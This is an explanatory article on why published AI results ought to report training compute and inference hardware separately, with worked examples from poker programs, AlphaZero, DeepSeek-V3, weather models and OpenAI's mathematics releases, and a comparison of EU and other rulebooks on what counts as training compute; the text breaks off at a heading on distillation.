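# Reporting Training Compute Separately from Inference Hardware in AI Results

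## What it takes to build an AI system and what it takes to run it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to build an AI model. Inference hardware is the chips and memory that run the model afterwards. A developer usually trains a model once, often on thousands of chips over weeks or months. The model then runs for as long as anyone uses it, which may take one machine or very many. Published results often give a single computing figure that covers only training or only running the model, or mixes the two, and some give no figure.

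The word "compute" makes this worse because it has several meanings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, uses it for chips together with the software and infrastructure around them, and notes that it can also mean the number of calculations per second or just the chips.

### Training and inference

A model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, plus a fixed recipe for combining them with an input. Training sets the numbers. For a language model, software first cuts text into tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. The model takes in a stretch of tokens and guesses the next one. The training software compares the guess with the actual next token, works backwards through the model to find how much each parameter contributed to the error, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced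 the error. It then repeats this on more text. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open language model with 32 billion parameters in its larger version, reports 5.5 trillion tokens for the initial phase of training alone.

Pre-training gives the model a broad base of information and usually takes most of the computation. For the largest models, it occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Post-training then refines the model. Developers may fine-tune it on chosen examples or use reinforcement learning, in which software rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. This takes less computation than pre-training, but not a trivial amount. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, pre-training and its extensions took about 47 days and post-training about 9.

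Inference means using the model once its parameters are set. A language model reads the user's tokens, calculates one new token, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Inference has no backward pass and changes no parameters, so each token takes less computation than it did in training. Some models use only part of their parameters, the active parameters, for any one token, which reduces the computation further. But the total grows with the number of tokens. "Reasoning" models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, so they need more computation per question than models that answer directly. They also need extra training to do this, so a gain in ability from reasoning can increase both training and inference computation.

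### Amounts, rates and chip-hours

The basic unit of computation is the floating-point operation, one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP counts these operations and measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s counts operations per second and measures the speed of a chip or a whole computer. The two differ in the same way as kilometres and kilometres per hour, but people write "FLOPs" for either one. A forum post, *Avoid the abbreviation "FLOPs"*, proposed dropping that form for this reason. One commenter quoted a comparison between the human brain and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in which "flops" seemed to mean a speed in one place and an amount in another. Another replied that the 10²³ quoted for GPT-3 had to be an amount, because the fastest supercomputer of the time managed only about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At full speed, that supercomputer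 would have taken about 28 hours to perform 10²³ operations.

A few units look like rates but measure amounts. A petaflop/s-day, for example, is the computation done in one day at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

A chip's speed also depends on how precisely it stores each number. The reference page *peak FLOPS* calculates that Nvidia's H100 chip peaks at about 989 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, using circuits built for multiplying matrices. It peaks at 66.9 trillion on 32-bit numbers, using its general-purpose circuits. Nvidia also doubles its ratings for data in which half the values are zero, although the chip does no more arithmetic. A peak speed without a stated number format can therefore be off by more than a factor of ten.

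Developers often report GPU-hours instead of FLOP. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is the kind of chip that does most AI work, and a GPU-hour is one GPU used for one hour. GPU-hours are easy to read off a bill, but converting them to operations requires knowing the type of chip and its utilisation. MaxText's *Performance metrics*, part of the documentation for a library that trains language models, defines utilisation as the model's operations per second divided by the hardware's peak. Real workloads fall well short of the peak because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

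*EngGPT2* (2026) shows how far chips fall short of their peak speed during training. It lists the GPU-hours and achieved speed for each phase of training its language model on Nvidia A100 chips, which peak at 312 trillion FLOP/s. Multiplying the GPU-hours by the 3,600 seconds in an hour and by the achieved speed gives the number of operations.

| Phase of EngGPT2's training | GPU-hours | Achieved speed per chip, trillion FLOP/s | Share of peak | Operations, FLOP |
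|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 235,000 | 65.5 | 21% | 5.5 × 10²² |
| Long-context training (longer inputs) | 2,000 | 43.7 | 14% | 3.1 × 10²⁰ |
| Mid-training (between pre- and post-training) | 12,000 | 25 | 8% | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| Post-training | 4,000 | varied | below 10% | 3.6 × 10²⁰ |

The total is about 5.7 × 10²² FLOP. An hour of pre-training involved more than two and a half times as much computation as an hour of mid-training on the same kind of chip. A reader who had only the total GPU-hours and assumed that the chips ran at peak speed would get nearly five times the true total.

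Hours on different chips also cannot be meaningfully added together. For the whole Olmo 3 series, *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) gives about 1.49 million GPU-hours for the final training runs and about 4.9 million hours on AMD's MI250X chips for generating synthetic training data (text written by other models). The developers reported the two figures separately, rather than as a total of 6.4 million, because an hour on one chip is not equivalent to an hour on the other. Each MI250X contains two processors, so they also had to choose what to count as a GPU, and they counted each processor separately.

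### Why training takes many chips and running may not

The most obvious reason to train a model on many chips at once is to save time. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model, on a cluster of 1,024 H100s. One H100 would have needed about 157 years to supply the same chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the cost is $2.75 million either way.

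Splitting training across many chips requires fast links between them. Each group of chips processes its own share of the text, and at every step the groups combine their adjustments so that all of them continue from the same parameters. A slow or broken chip can therefore hold up the rest. Training also needs more memory than running the system, because the software keeps intermediate results and a record of recent adjustments alongside the parameters.

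Running a trained model takes only enough memory to hold its parameters and the text it is processing, and enough speed to answer in reasonable time. One machine is enough for a model of Olmo 3's size, while a single copy of the largest models needs several chips or several machines. A popular service runs many copies, but they do not need to exchange data, so an operator can add them one at a time and in different places. The number of chips a service uses therefore depends on how many people use it as well as on the hardware each copy needs.

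### Libratus and Pluribus

The compute needed to train a system can differ widely from the hardware needed to run it, as with two poker programs built by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University. In January 2017, Libratus beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em over 120,000 hands. In 2019, Pluribus, a joint project with Facebook, beat professionals at the six-player game. Neither is a language model, but the distinction between training and inference still applies. Each program trained before any match by playing against copies of itself to compute a general strategy, which Brown and Sandholm call the blueprint. Inference took place during the match, when the program searched for a better strategy for the current hand.

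Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019) gives all four figures. Libratus used around 15 million core-hours to develop its strategies and 1,400 processor cores to play. Pluribus used 12,400 core-hours and 28 cores. (A core-hour is one core of an ordinary processor in use for an hour.) Dividing one program's figures by the other's:

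- training: 15,000,000 ÷ 12,400 ≈ 1,210
- hardware for play: 1,400 ÷ 28 = 50

Pluribus needed a fiftieth of the hardware to play, but its training compute fell by a factor 24 times as large. Someone who assumed both had fallen by the same factor as training compute would have expected Pluribus to play on about one core.

The saving in play came mainly from a change in the search. Starting in the third of the four betting rounds, Libratus searched every line of play to the end of the hand, which is impractical with six players. Pluribus searches only a few moves ahead and assumes that each player will then follow one of four ready-made strategies. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, write that this probably reduces computation and memory by five orders of magnitude or more, compared with searching six-player hands to the end. They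 suspect that two improvements to the self-play algorithm made it about three times and two times faster, or about six times faster together. Much of the remaining gap in self-play presumably comes from a coarser blueprint, which is enough for Pluribus because it normally follows the blueprint only in the first betting round and searches after that.

So the figures can vary separately, but they are not independent. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, write that a finer blueprint would have played better but would have needed more memory or slowed down the search. They chose the blueprint's size so that the program would fit on a machine with 128 GB of memory, which means the hardware they planned to use for play limited what they trained.

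The figure of 15 million core-hours is uncertain. *PSC System Powers Libratus, and More* (2017), from the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center, whose computer ran the program, gives 19 million. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Libratus*, give about 25 million: 13 million for experiments and evaluation, 6 million for the blueprint, 3 million for the search during play and 3 million for a module that patched weaknesses in the strategy during the match. If only the blueprints are compared, the ratio of Libratus to Pluribus is about 480 instead of 1,210. Libratus also used only 14 of the 28 cores in each of the supercomputer's nodes (its individual machines). Leaving out the idle cores halves the blueprint ratio to about 240. It also halves the ratio for play to 25, if Pluribus kept all of its own cores busy. On each of these counts, training shrank by roughly ten times as much as the playing hardware,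 or more.

The same breakdown separates inference hardware from inference compute, the amount of work done in running a system. One game ran on 1,400 cores, while search over the whole 20-day match used 3 million core-hours, or about 25 core-hours a hand. The match total is half the number of core-hours used to compute the blueprint. The event needed more than 1,400 cores because the program played up to eight games at once and reworked its strategy overnight. The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center counted approximately 600 nodes in use, compared with 50 for a single game.

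Anyone who wants to repeat the work needs to know how much compute training took. Pluribus's blueprint took eight days on one 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 at the cloud prices of the time, while Libratus's took a large share of a supercomputer. Someone who only wants to run the finished program needs to know just the inference hardware, which for Pluribus means the 28 cores and the memory. A researcher comparing methods needs both figures, because a method can use less compute in training by searching more during play, or the reverse. Regulators have mostly relied on training compute, which a developer can estimate before release and which some laws use as a threshold for legal duties. They are also concerned with who could run a model once they had a copy, and how many copies they could run at a time, both of which depend on inference hardware.

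## Reading the hardware description in a published result

Carnegie Mellon University reported the training and playing hardware of its two poker programs side by side. More often, a reader has to find the training cluster in one section of a paper, the test conditions in an appendix and the rivals' settings in a footnote. A reader can find most of the important information by asking four questions.

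1. What trained the system? Look for the type of chip, the number of chips and how long they ran.
2. What generated its training data? Another model, or an earlier version of the same one, may have produced games or text on a separate set of chips.
3. What ran the system in the reported test? Besides the machine, this includes the time or the number of tokens allowed for each answer.
4. What did its rivals run on, and with what settings?

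The next step is to record what the description leaves out. Calculating training compute requires both the number of chips and the training time. A cost in dollars depends on the hourly price used to calculate it. If a figure could refer to either training or inference, leaving it unassigned is safer than guessing.

### AlphaZero

In December 2017, Google's AI company DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from only the rules. It combines a neural network with a search. The network estimates which moves in a position are promising and how the game will end, and the search uses those estimates to decide which lines of play to follow further. During training, the program plays against itself, and the software then adjusts the network to predict more accurately which moves the search will choose and who will win.

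Playing the games and adjusting the network are separate jobs, and DeepMind used separate hardware for them. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) report in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that they used 5,000 first-generation TPUs (tensor processing units, Google's own AI chips) to play the games and 64 second-generation TPUs to train the network. Training for chess took nine hours and 44 million games.

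AlphaZero then played 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 world champion among chess programs. AlphaZero ran on one machine with four TPUs. Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads, which are streams of instructions run in parallel, and had a 1 GB hash table, which stores positions it has already examined. Each program had one minute per move. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

All four questions therefore have an answer, and the second matters most for the total. Nine hours on 5,000 chips is 45,000 TPU-hours, while nine hours on 64 chips is 576. Self-play clearly took most of the hardware, even allowing for the difference in speed between the two chip generations. A reader who looked only for the chips that trained the network would find 64 and miss the other 5,000. Definitions of training compute may include or exclude self-play, but a description that omits it is misleading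 in either case.

The match needed far less compute than self-play. Each move used four TPUs for one minute, or four TPU-minutes, so the 45,000 TPU-hours of self-play would have been enough for 675,000 moves at that rate.

The description of the match also omits the generation of AlphaZero's four TPUs and the model of processor that ran Stockfish's 64 threads.

### The dispute with Stockfish's supporters

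Chess players and programmers objected to the result within days. They complained about the resources used for training and about the conditions of the match, and people often treated the two complaints as one.

The complaint about training was directed at the claim that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of learning. Doggers's *AlphaZero Chess* reported that Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, called this "highly misleading" because of the hardware used in those four hours. Romstad was right, because four hours on 5,000 chips is 20,000 TPU-hours, and a single TPU would have needed more than two years to play the same games. The Register's *Checkmate* reported a similar calculation by Jose Camacho Collados, an AI researcher and international chess master, but mistakenly gave two years as the training time per TPU. Two years is the total for all the TPUs, each of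 which ran for four hours.

Complaints about the match between AlphaZero and Stockfish covered both settings and hardware. Romstad said that a fixed minute per move stopped Stockfish from spending extra time at critical points, a feature its programmers had worked hard on. The version was a year old, it used more threads than anyone had properly tested, and its hash table was much too small for that many threads. AlphaZero ran on custom chips that nobody outside Google could buy. Camacho Collados added that programs in the Top Chess Engine Championship, the main computer chess tournament, all play on the same processor.

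Some critics judged the fairness of the match by the training hardware. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura put little faith in the result because he believed AlphaZero was using Google's supercomputer while Stockfish had something like a laptop. The 5,000 TPUs that played the training games could fairly be called a supercomputer, but AlphaZero played the match on one machine with four TPUs. The Register made the same mistake when it compared Stockfish's 64 threads with the 5,064 TPUs used in training instead of the four used in the match.

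A year later DeepMind reran the match. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*, December 2018) reports that Stockfish had 44 processor cores, as it does in the championship, and managed its own time. ChessBase's *The full AlphaZero paper is published at long last* (2018) adds the size of the new hash table.

| | 2017 preprint | 2018 paper |
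|---|---|---|
| Played the training games | 5,000 first-generation TPUs | 5,000 first-generation TPUs |
| Trained the network | 64 second-generation TPUs | 16 second-generation TPUs |
| Training time for chess | 9 hours | about 9 hours |
| Training time for Go | 34 hours | 13 days |
| Ran AlphaZero in the match | one machine with 4 TPUs | one machine with 4 first-generation TPUs and 44 processor cores |
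| Ran Stockfish in the match | 64 threads, 1 GB hash table | 44 cores, 32 GB hash table |
| Time allowed | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game plus 15 seconds per move |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |

The rerun addressed the complaint about settings. AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish and a variant with a strong opening book (a library of prepared first moves).

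AlphaZero still won with only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, which answers much of the complaint about match hardware. McGourty (2018) notes in *AlphaZero really is that good* that Stockfish came out ahead when AlphaZero had only a thirtieth. On a fixed machine, less time means proportionally less inference compute, so anyone who attributes the result to hardware has to argue that AlphaZero's machine was effectively more than ten times as powerful as Stockfish's. The two machines can't be compared exactly, because Stockfish cannot use TPUs. Silver and colleagues compare the speed at which a first-generation TPU runs a network to that of Nvidia's Titan V graphics card, and ChessBase prices a card with nearly the same performance at $1,200. Four of those would cost $4,800, which is a lot for a chess player but far less than the price of a supercomputer.

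The 2018 paper did not answer the complaint about training, and could hardly have done so. It still lists the 5,000 TPUs, now with a note that they were used only during training. That note should have ended claims that AlphaZero played its matches on a supercomputer, but the figure of "four hours" for training is as misleading as before. The compute used in training does not make the match unfair, however, because Stockfish also had years of work behind it, by programmers and strong players whose effort nobody has measured in TPU-hours. In 2017, Romstad distinguished between creating such a program and running it. He predicted that one might run on ordinary computers within a few years, while the hardware to create one would remain beyond the reach of hobbyists and average-sized companies.

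Two rows of the table show why a quoted figure needs to come with a version and a game. The number of second-generation TPUs fell from 64 to 16 with no explanation. The count may have changed from chips to boards, since Google mounted four of these chips on each board, but this is a guess. The difference for Go is larger. With 5,000 TPUs, 34 hours of self-play uses 170,000 TPU-hours and 13 days uses 1.56 million, so "the training compute of AlphaZero" could be off by a factor of nine depending on which paper a reader opened.

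Second-hand accounts can add errors of their own. ChessBase gives the hash table in the first match as 32 MB, which would have severely weakened Stockfish, but the preprint gives 1 GB, about 30 times as much.

### DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its language model DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a breakdown of the training, which ran on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips.

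| Phase | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer inputs | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

This is a good description of what trained the system. The cluster had 2,048 GPUs, so the reported GPU-hours work out to about 57 days. The figures are also consistent, since DeepSeek gives 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, which comes to 2,664,000 GPU-hours for 14.8 trillion tokens.

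The dollar figure is less reliable than the GPU-hours because DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying those hours by an assumed rental price of $2. It therefore excludes salaries, payments for data, and the purchase price of the cluster. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to predict that a model of this size should need about 2.5 million GPU-hours and $2.9 million. The predicted hours are within about 10% of DeepSeek's, but the predicted cost is only about half of DeepSeek's figure, mostly because the prediction used a lower price per hour.

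DeepSeek also states that the total leaves out earlier research and ablation experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. An ablation changes or removes one component to see what difference it makes. Some of these experiments were large. DeepSeek first tested whether it could train with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed of the main calculations compared with 16-bit numbers. It trained two smaller models on about a trillion tokens each and compared them with 16-bit versions. Training DeepSeek-V3 itself took 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens. The smaller models will have needed less, but they were only one line of research among many.

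During post-training, DeepSeek transferred reasoning ability to DeepSeek-V3 from one of its R1 reasoning models by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The cost table also has no line for training the R1 model or for running it to produce those outputs, and the 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training are too few to have covered much of either.

### How others read the $5.6 million

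The exclusions are in the same paragraph as the total, but the number is mostly quoted without them. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* describes wide popular attention and reports that DeepSeek had nearly matched the leading models at a small fraction of their training and inference costs. The $5.576 million can support only the claim about training costs, because it doesn't measure the cost of running the model.

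*LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models across academic disciplines, compares the $5.6 million with an estimated $50–100 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and concludes that DeepSeek-V3 was much more cost-efficient. That may well be true, but the two figures may not cover the same expenses. DeepSeek's covers one final run at an assumed rental price. If the GPT-4 estimate includes experiments, staff or hardware purchases, some of the gap comes from the difference in what was counted.

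Comparing GPU-hours avoids the question of price. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives 30.84 million H100 hours for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, about 11 times DeepSeek-V3's total, although Llama's performance was similar or worse. Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, also about 11 times DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters, so the smaller number of active parameters probably explains much of the difference. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* also mentions that some people doubt DeepSeek's numbers. The close match with the predicted hours is evidence that the final run was about as large as DeepSeek reported, but it doesn't show how much work came before that run.

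Even a check of the figure can go wrong. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), which tests AI systems that write research reports, describes a case in which a human annotator marked as right the statement that DeepSeek-V3 took "2,788M" GPU-hours and about $5.6 million. An automated fact-checker correctly flagged the hours as a thousand times too high, since the correct figure is 2.788 million. Division would also have exposed the error, because 2.788 billion GPU-hours on 2,048 GPUs would take 155 years. But the fact-checker wrongly labeled the $5.6 million an outside estimate that did not appear in DeepSeek's paper. The figure is in the paper's first table, next to the assumption behind it.

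### What serves DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek describes the training cluster and the deployment of the model in separate parts of its report. The deployment part covers prefilling, in which the model processes the user's text, separately from decoding, in which it writes the answer. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 GPUs, but a reader can't tell from that number how many chips a copy of the model needs to run.

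The model's size sets a lower limit on the memory needed to run it. At 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, 671 billion parameters take up 671 GB. Each machine in DeepSeek's cluster has eight H800s with 80 GB of memory each, or 640 GB in total, so one copy of the model in this format needs more than one such machine. The amount of calculation per token depends mostly on the 37 billion parameters active for that token, but all 671 billion have to be in memory.

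Some parts of the design also affect training and inference differently. DeepSeek-V3 compresses the data it stores about earlier tokens, which saves memory when it generates text. During training, it has an additional module that predicts tokens further ahead. An operator can remove this module when running the model or keep it to speed up generation, so the system DeepSeek trained is slightly larger than the one an operator has to run.

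DeepSeek compares its model's scores with those of closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose developers have not published the hardware used. The comparison can show that the models perform similarly, but not that one needs less hardware than another.

### Weather models and claims of speed

Weather forecasting models have some of the widest gaps between the compute needed for training and for running. *GraphCast* (2022) reports that training DeepMind's global weather model of the same name took about four weeks on 32 TPU devices. *Super Resolution On Global Weather Forecasts* (2024), which builds on the model, says it has a "relatively low computation requirement" and produces a 10-day forecast in under a minute on one TPU. Both descriptions are correct, but the second covers only running the model.

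NeuralGCM combines a conventional atmospheric simulation with neural networks. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) covers both training and running in a single table, a good example for other papers to follow. The number in each version's name is its grid spacing in degrees, and the ENS version produces ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that show the range of possible weather. The device-hours below are the number of devices multiplied by the training time.

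| Model | Hardware for training | Training time | Device-hours | Time for a 10-day forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 32 TPU devices | about 4 weeks | 21,500 | under 1 minute on one TPU |
| NeuralGCM 2.8° | 16 TPU v4 | 1 day | 384 | 2.5 seconds on one TPU v4 core |
| NeuralGCM 1.4° | 16 TPU v4 | 1 week | 2,690 | 12.6 seconds on one TPU v4 core |
| NeuralGCM 0.7° | 256 TPU v4 | 3 weeks | 129,000 | 119 seconds on one TPU v4 core |
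| NeuralGCM ENS (1.4°) | 128 TPU v5e | 10 days | 30,700 | 12.4 seconds on one TPU v4 core |

The two versions with a 1.4° grid both take about 12.5 seconds per forecast and need around 1 GB of memory, but the ensemble version took 11 times as many device-hours to train, on a different type of chip. Readers could not infer this difference from the running figures. Going from the coarsest grid to the finest multiplies the training device-hours by 336, the forecast time by 48 and the memory for running by 16.

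NeuralGCM's table is clear, but it lists the training hardware in devices and the hardware for running the model as a single core, and a chip can contain more than one core. Anyone who wants to divide one figure by the other has to convert them to the same unit first.

Developers often compare the speed of AI weather models with that of conventional models. A conventional model solves physics equations for how air, heat and moisture move across a grid, and it repeats all of this work for every forecast. An AI model does much of its work during training. Comparing the two on a single forecast therefore includes nearly all of the conventional model's computation but only a small part of the AI model's.

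If a model's training took T device-hours, each forecast takes r, and the model makes N forecasts over its lifetime, then the average device time per forecast is T/N + r. For GraphCast, T is about 21,500 hours and r is under one minute. A weather service that made four forecasts a day for a year would make 1,460, so training would add nearly 15 device-hours to each, almost 900 times the one minute in the description. Training and running would contribute equally only after about 1.3 million forecasts.

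The claims of speed can still be true. Fifteen hours on one TPU may still be far less computation than a supercomputer uses for a conventional forecast, and a service that already has the trained model can reasonably ignore the computation someone else used to train it. Someone who needs a warning quickly also cares about the minute rather than the average. But the comparison doesn't show that AI forecasting as a whole needs thousands of times less computation.

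Neither figure includes the computing used to produce the training data. GraphCast was trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European forecasting centre ECMWF made by combining old observations with a conventional weather model. GraphCast replaces the forecasting step, but it still needs an estimate of the atmosphere's current state to start from, which weather centres also produce with conventional models.

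### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, gives one figure for computation: the average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a version of OpenAI's chatbot that works longer on each question. It does not disclose the training compute, or the type or number of chips used to train or run the model.

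The three hours of ChatGPT Pro are a partial description of what ran the system. They suggest that an ordinary result took an amount of computation that a paying customer could use in an afternoon. But the amount of computation in an hour of ChatGPT Pro can vary. Converting it to FLOP would require knowing which model the service uses, which chips it runs on and how many of them work on one question. OpenAI can change any of these, so the three hours can't be compared with the GPU-hours in DeepSeek's table.

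It is also unclear which problems the average covers. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model, and most of the results came from one fixed procedure, with a few exceptions such as work on the Riemann zeta function. If the model spent three hours on every problem, including those on which it made no progress, the total was about 12,000 hours, or 32 hours for each family of results. Repeating a success would then take three hours, but finding one among problems of unknown difficulty would take closer to 32.

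The only information on training comes from the previous month, September, when OpenAI said an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems in "less than a month of training", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. This has the same flaw as AlphaZero's four hours, because it gives a time without a number of chips. A 30-day month on a cluster the size of DeepSeek's would be about 1.5 million GPU-hours, while a month on 100,000 chips would be 72 million. It is also unclear whether the month covers all of the model's training or only the latest phase.

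An advisory group on mathematics and AI that OpenAI set up at the Institute for Advanced Study had urged companies to disclose the model, prompts and compute behind such results. OpenAI reported the compute used to run the model, in its own unit, but not the compute used to train it.

An earlier release was measured in dollars instead of hours. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced ten results in August 2026, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company's estimate that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000, or $200 per problem. The tokens came from an early version of Astra, but the estimate used the price of a different model, Sol. It also excludes the later work of preparing the manuscripts, which people did with help from the same model. Even so,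 dividing the $2,000 by Sol's published price per token gives a rough number of tokens, which is a more useful starting point for estimating inference compute than hours of a service whose hardware OpenAI has not described.

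## Deciding what counts as training compute

DeepSeek reported 2.788 million GPU-hours for DeepSeek-V3, excluding its earlier experiments and the training of the R1 model used to train its reasoning. Neither omission was an error, because "training compute" has no single definition. A developer can count only the run that produced the final parameters, or also include earlier experiments, the generation of training data, and the training of other models used in the process. These choices can change the total by a factor of three or more.

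What counts as training compute matters legally in the European Union, where the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act's preamble gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples of what to include, which leaves most of the difficult cases open. Four rulebooks address these cases, but their rules often conflict.

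The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives "training compute" two meanings. To check a model against the 10²⁵ threshold, developers should generally count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, apart from a list of exceptions. For smaller models, the Commission counts only the computation that contributes directly to updating the parameters. The Commission will base its enforcement on this interpretation.

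In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose different rules. They count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. They describe this as inclusion by default, although it leaves out a good deal in practice. A developer could also omit smaller items that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asked about them.

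The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, is the shortest of the four and has no specific rules for synthetic data, distillation or reinforcement learning.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends that developers count all the money and compute they use on a project, because they could hide computation in any exempt activity. It allows two exemptions, one for free and open resources made by others and one for work that only reduces risks to society. Its other four principles are to accept reasonable estimates, require itemised reports, set separate thresholds for cost and compute, and update the rules regularly.

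| Does it count? | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments and abandoned branches | No, if they only taught people something | No | No, if discarded | Yes |
| Private synthetic data | Yes, with discarded samples | No, if reusable | No rule | Yes |
| Public synthetic data | No | No, if reusable | No rule | No, if free and made by others |
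| Answers written during reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | No rule | Yes |
| Training a teacher for distillation | No | No | No rule | Yes, unless free and open |
| Training auxiliary models | No | Only if they and the main model learn from each other | No, if trained separately | Yes |
| Merged models | Yes, all their training | Shared base once, plus each model's own training | Yes, if trained further together | Yes, unless free and open |
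| Recomputation to save memory | No | No, in effect | No | Yes |
| Safety testing | No | No | No rule | No, if it only reduces risk |
| Safety training | Yes | Yes | No exemption | No, if it only reduces risk |

### Inference as part of training

Some models have to run during training because they learn from their own output. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned from games against itself, and its search ran the network many times before each move.

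Erben and colleagues estimate that generating one move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and learning from it took about 10¹¹. Generating moves therefore made up about 99.8% of the total computation, all of which would be left out if only the parameter updates were counted.

Generating a move does not change any parameters, but it counts as training compute under their rules because the move depends on what the network has learned so far, and the resulting positions would be much less useful for training a different network. The same search during a match would count as inference, because no network learns from its output.

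Language models do something similar in reinforcement learning, where they write several answers to each problem and the software rewards the better ones. Writing a token takes roughly 2 operations per active parameter, and learning from one takes about 6 (the next section explains both numbers). If the model learns from every answer it writes, writing takes 2 of every 8 operations, or 25%. If it learns from only one in ten, writing takes 20 operations for every 6 used for learning, or 77% of the total. Writing's share is still lower than in AlphaGo Zero, because a language model usually generates each token without first searching through many continuations. Adding such a search would raise the share.

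Until recently, this choice hardly affected the total because post-training used so little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 took about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1% of its pre-training. DeepSeek-V3's post-training took only 0.2% of its GPU-hours. For DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of about 20% for post-training, which they say they would not have predicted a year earlier. That estimate covers only one model, and they found that other developers of reasoning models had not shared comparable details. It also doesn't separate the compute used to write answers from the rest of post-training. If writing answers took 77% of it, as in the example above, a rule that ignored writing would miss about 15% of R1's total.

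### Synthetic data and its discarded samples

Using a model to generate training data before training begins is also inference, but the rulebooks treat it differently. The Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including samples the developer discarded. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer keeps the best 10, all 100 count, because the developer needed all of them to find those 10. The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public data.

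Erben and colleagues would exclude reusable synthetic data from training compute, whether the data is public or private. They argue that a developer can store it and train other models on it, just like human-written text, which takes no FLOP to write. An auditor may also be unable to tell which parts of a dataset are synthetic or which model generated them. They add that discarded samples make it impossible to assign a consistent FLOP count to each sample, because the same example could be the best of 10 attempts or of 100. However, they acknowledge that the Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation as something to count.

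The point about discarded samples is strongest for data that a developer buys, because a developer that generates its own data can record how many tokens its model wrote. For data from elsewhere, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), an earlier draft of the Commission's rules, already allowed reasonable estimates if the developer documented its method.

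Producing synthetic data can take a lot of compute, such as the 4.9 million chip-hours used for the Olmo 3 series. Under the Commission's rule, a company would have to count that compute if it kept the data private but could apparently leave it out if it published the data. The model would be equally capable either way, so the exemption makes more sense for data a developer finds than for data it generates.

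Casper and colleagues anticipate this problem by suggesting that regulators count anything the same developer released shortly before the project began, for example within six months, though they exempt free resources from other developers. They also give synthetic data as one reason for a separate threshold on cost. With only one threshold, a developer could stay under a compute limit by paying people to write text, which takes no computation, or under a cost limit by generating text with a model, which is cheaper but takes a lot of computation.

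### Distillation

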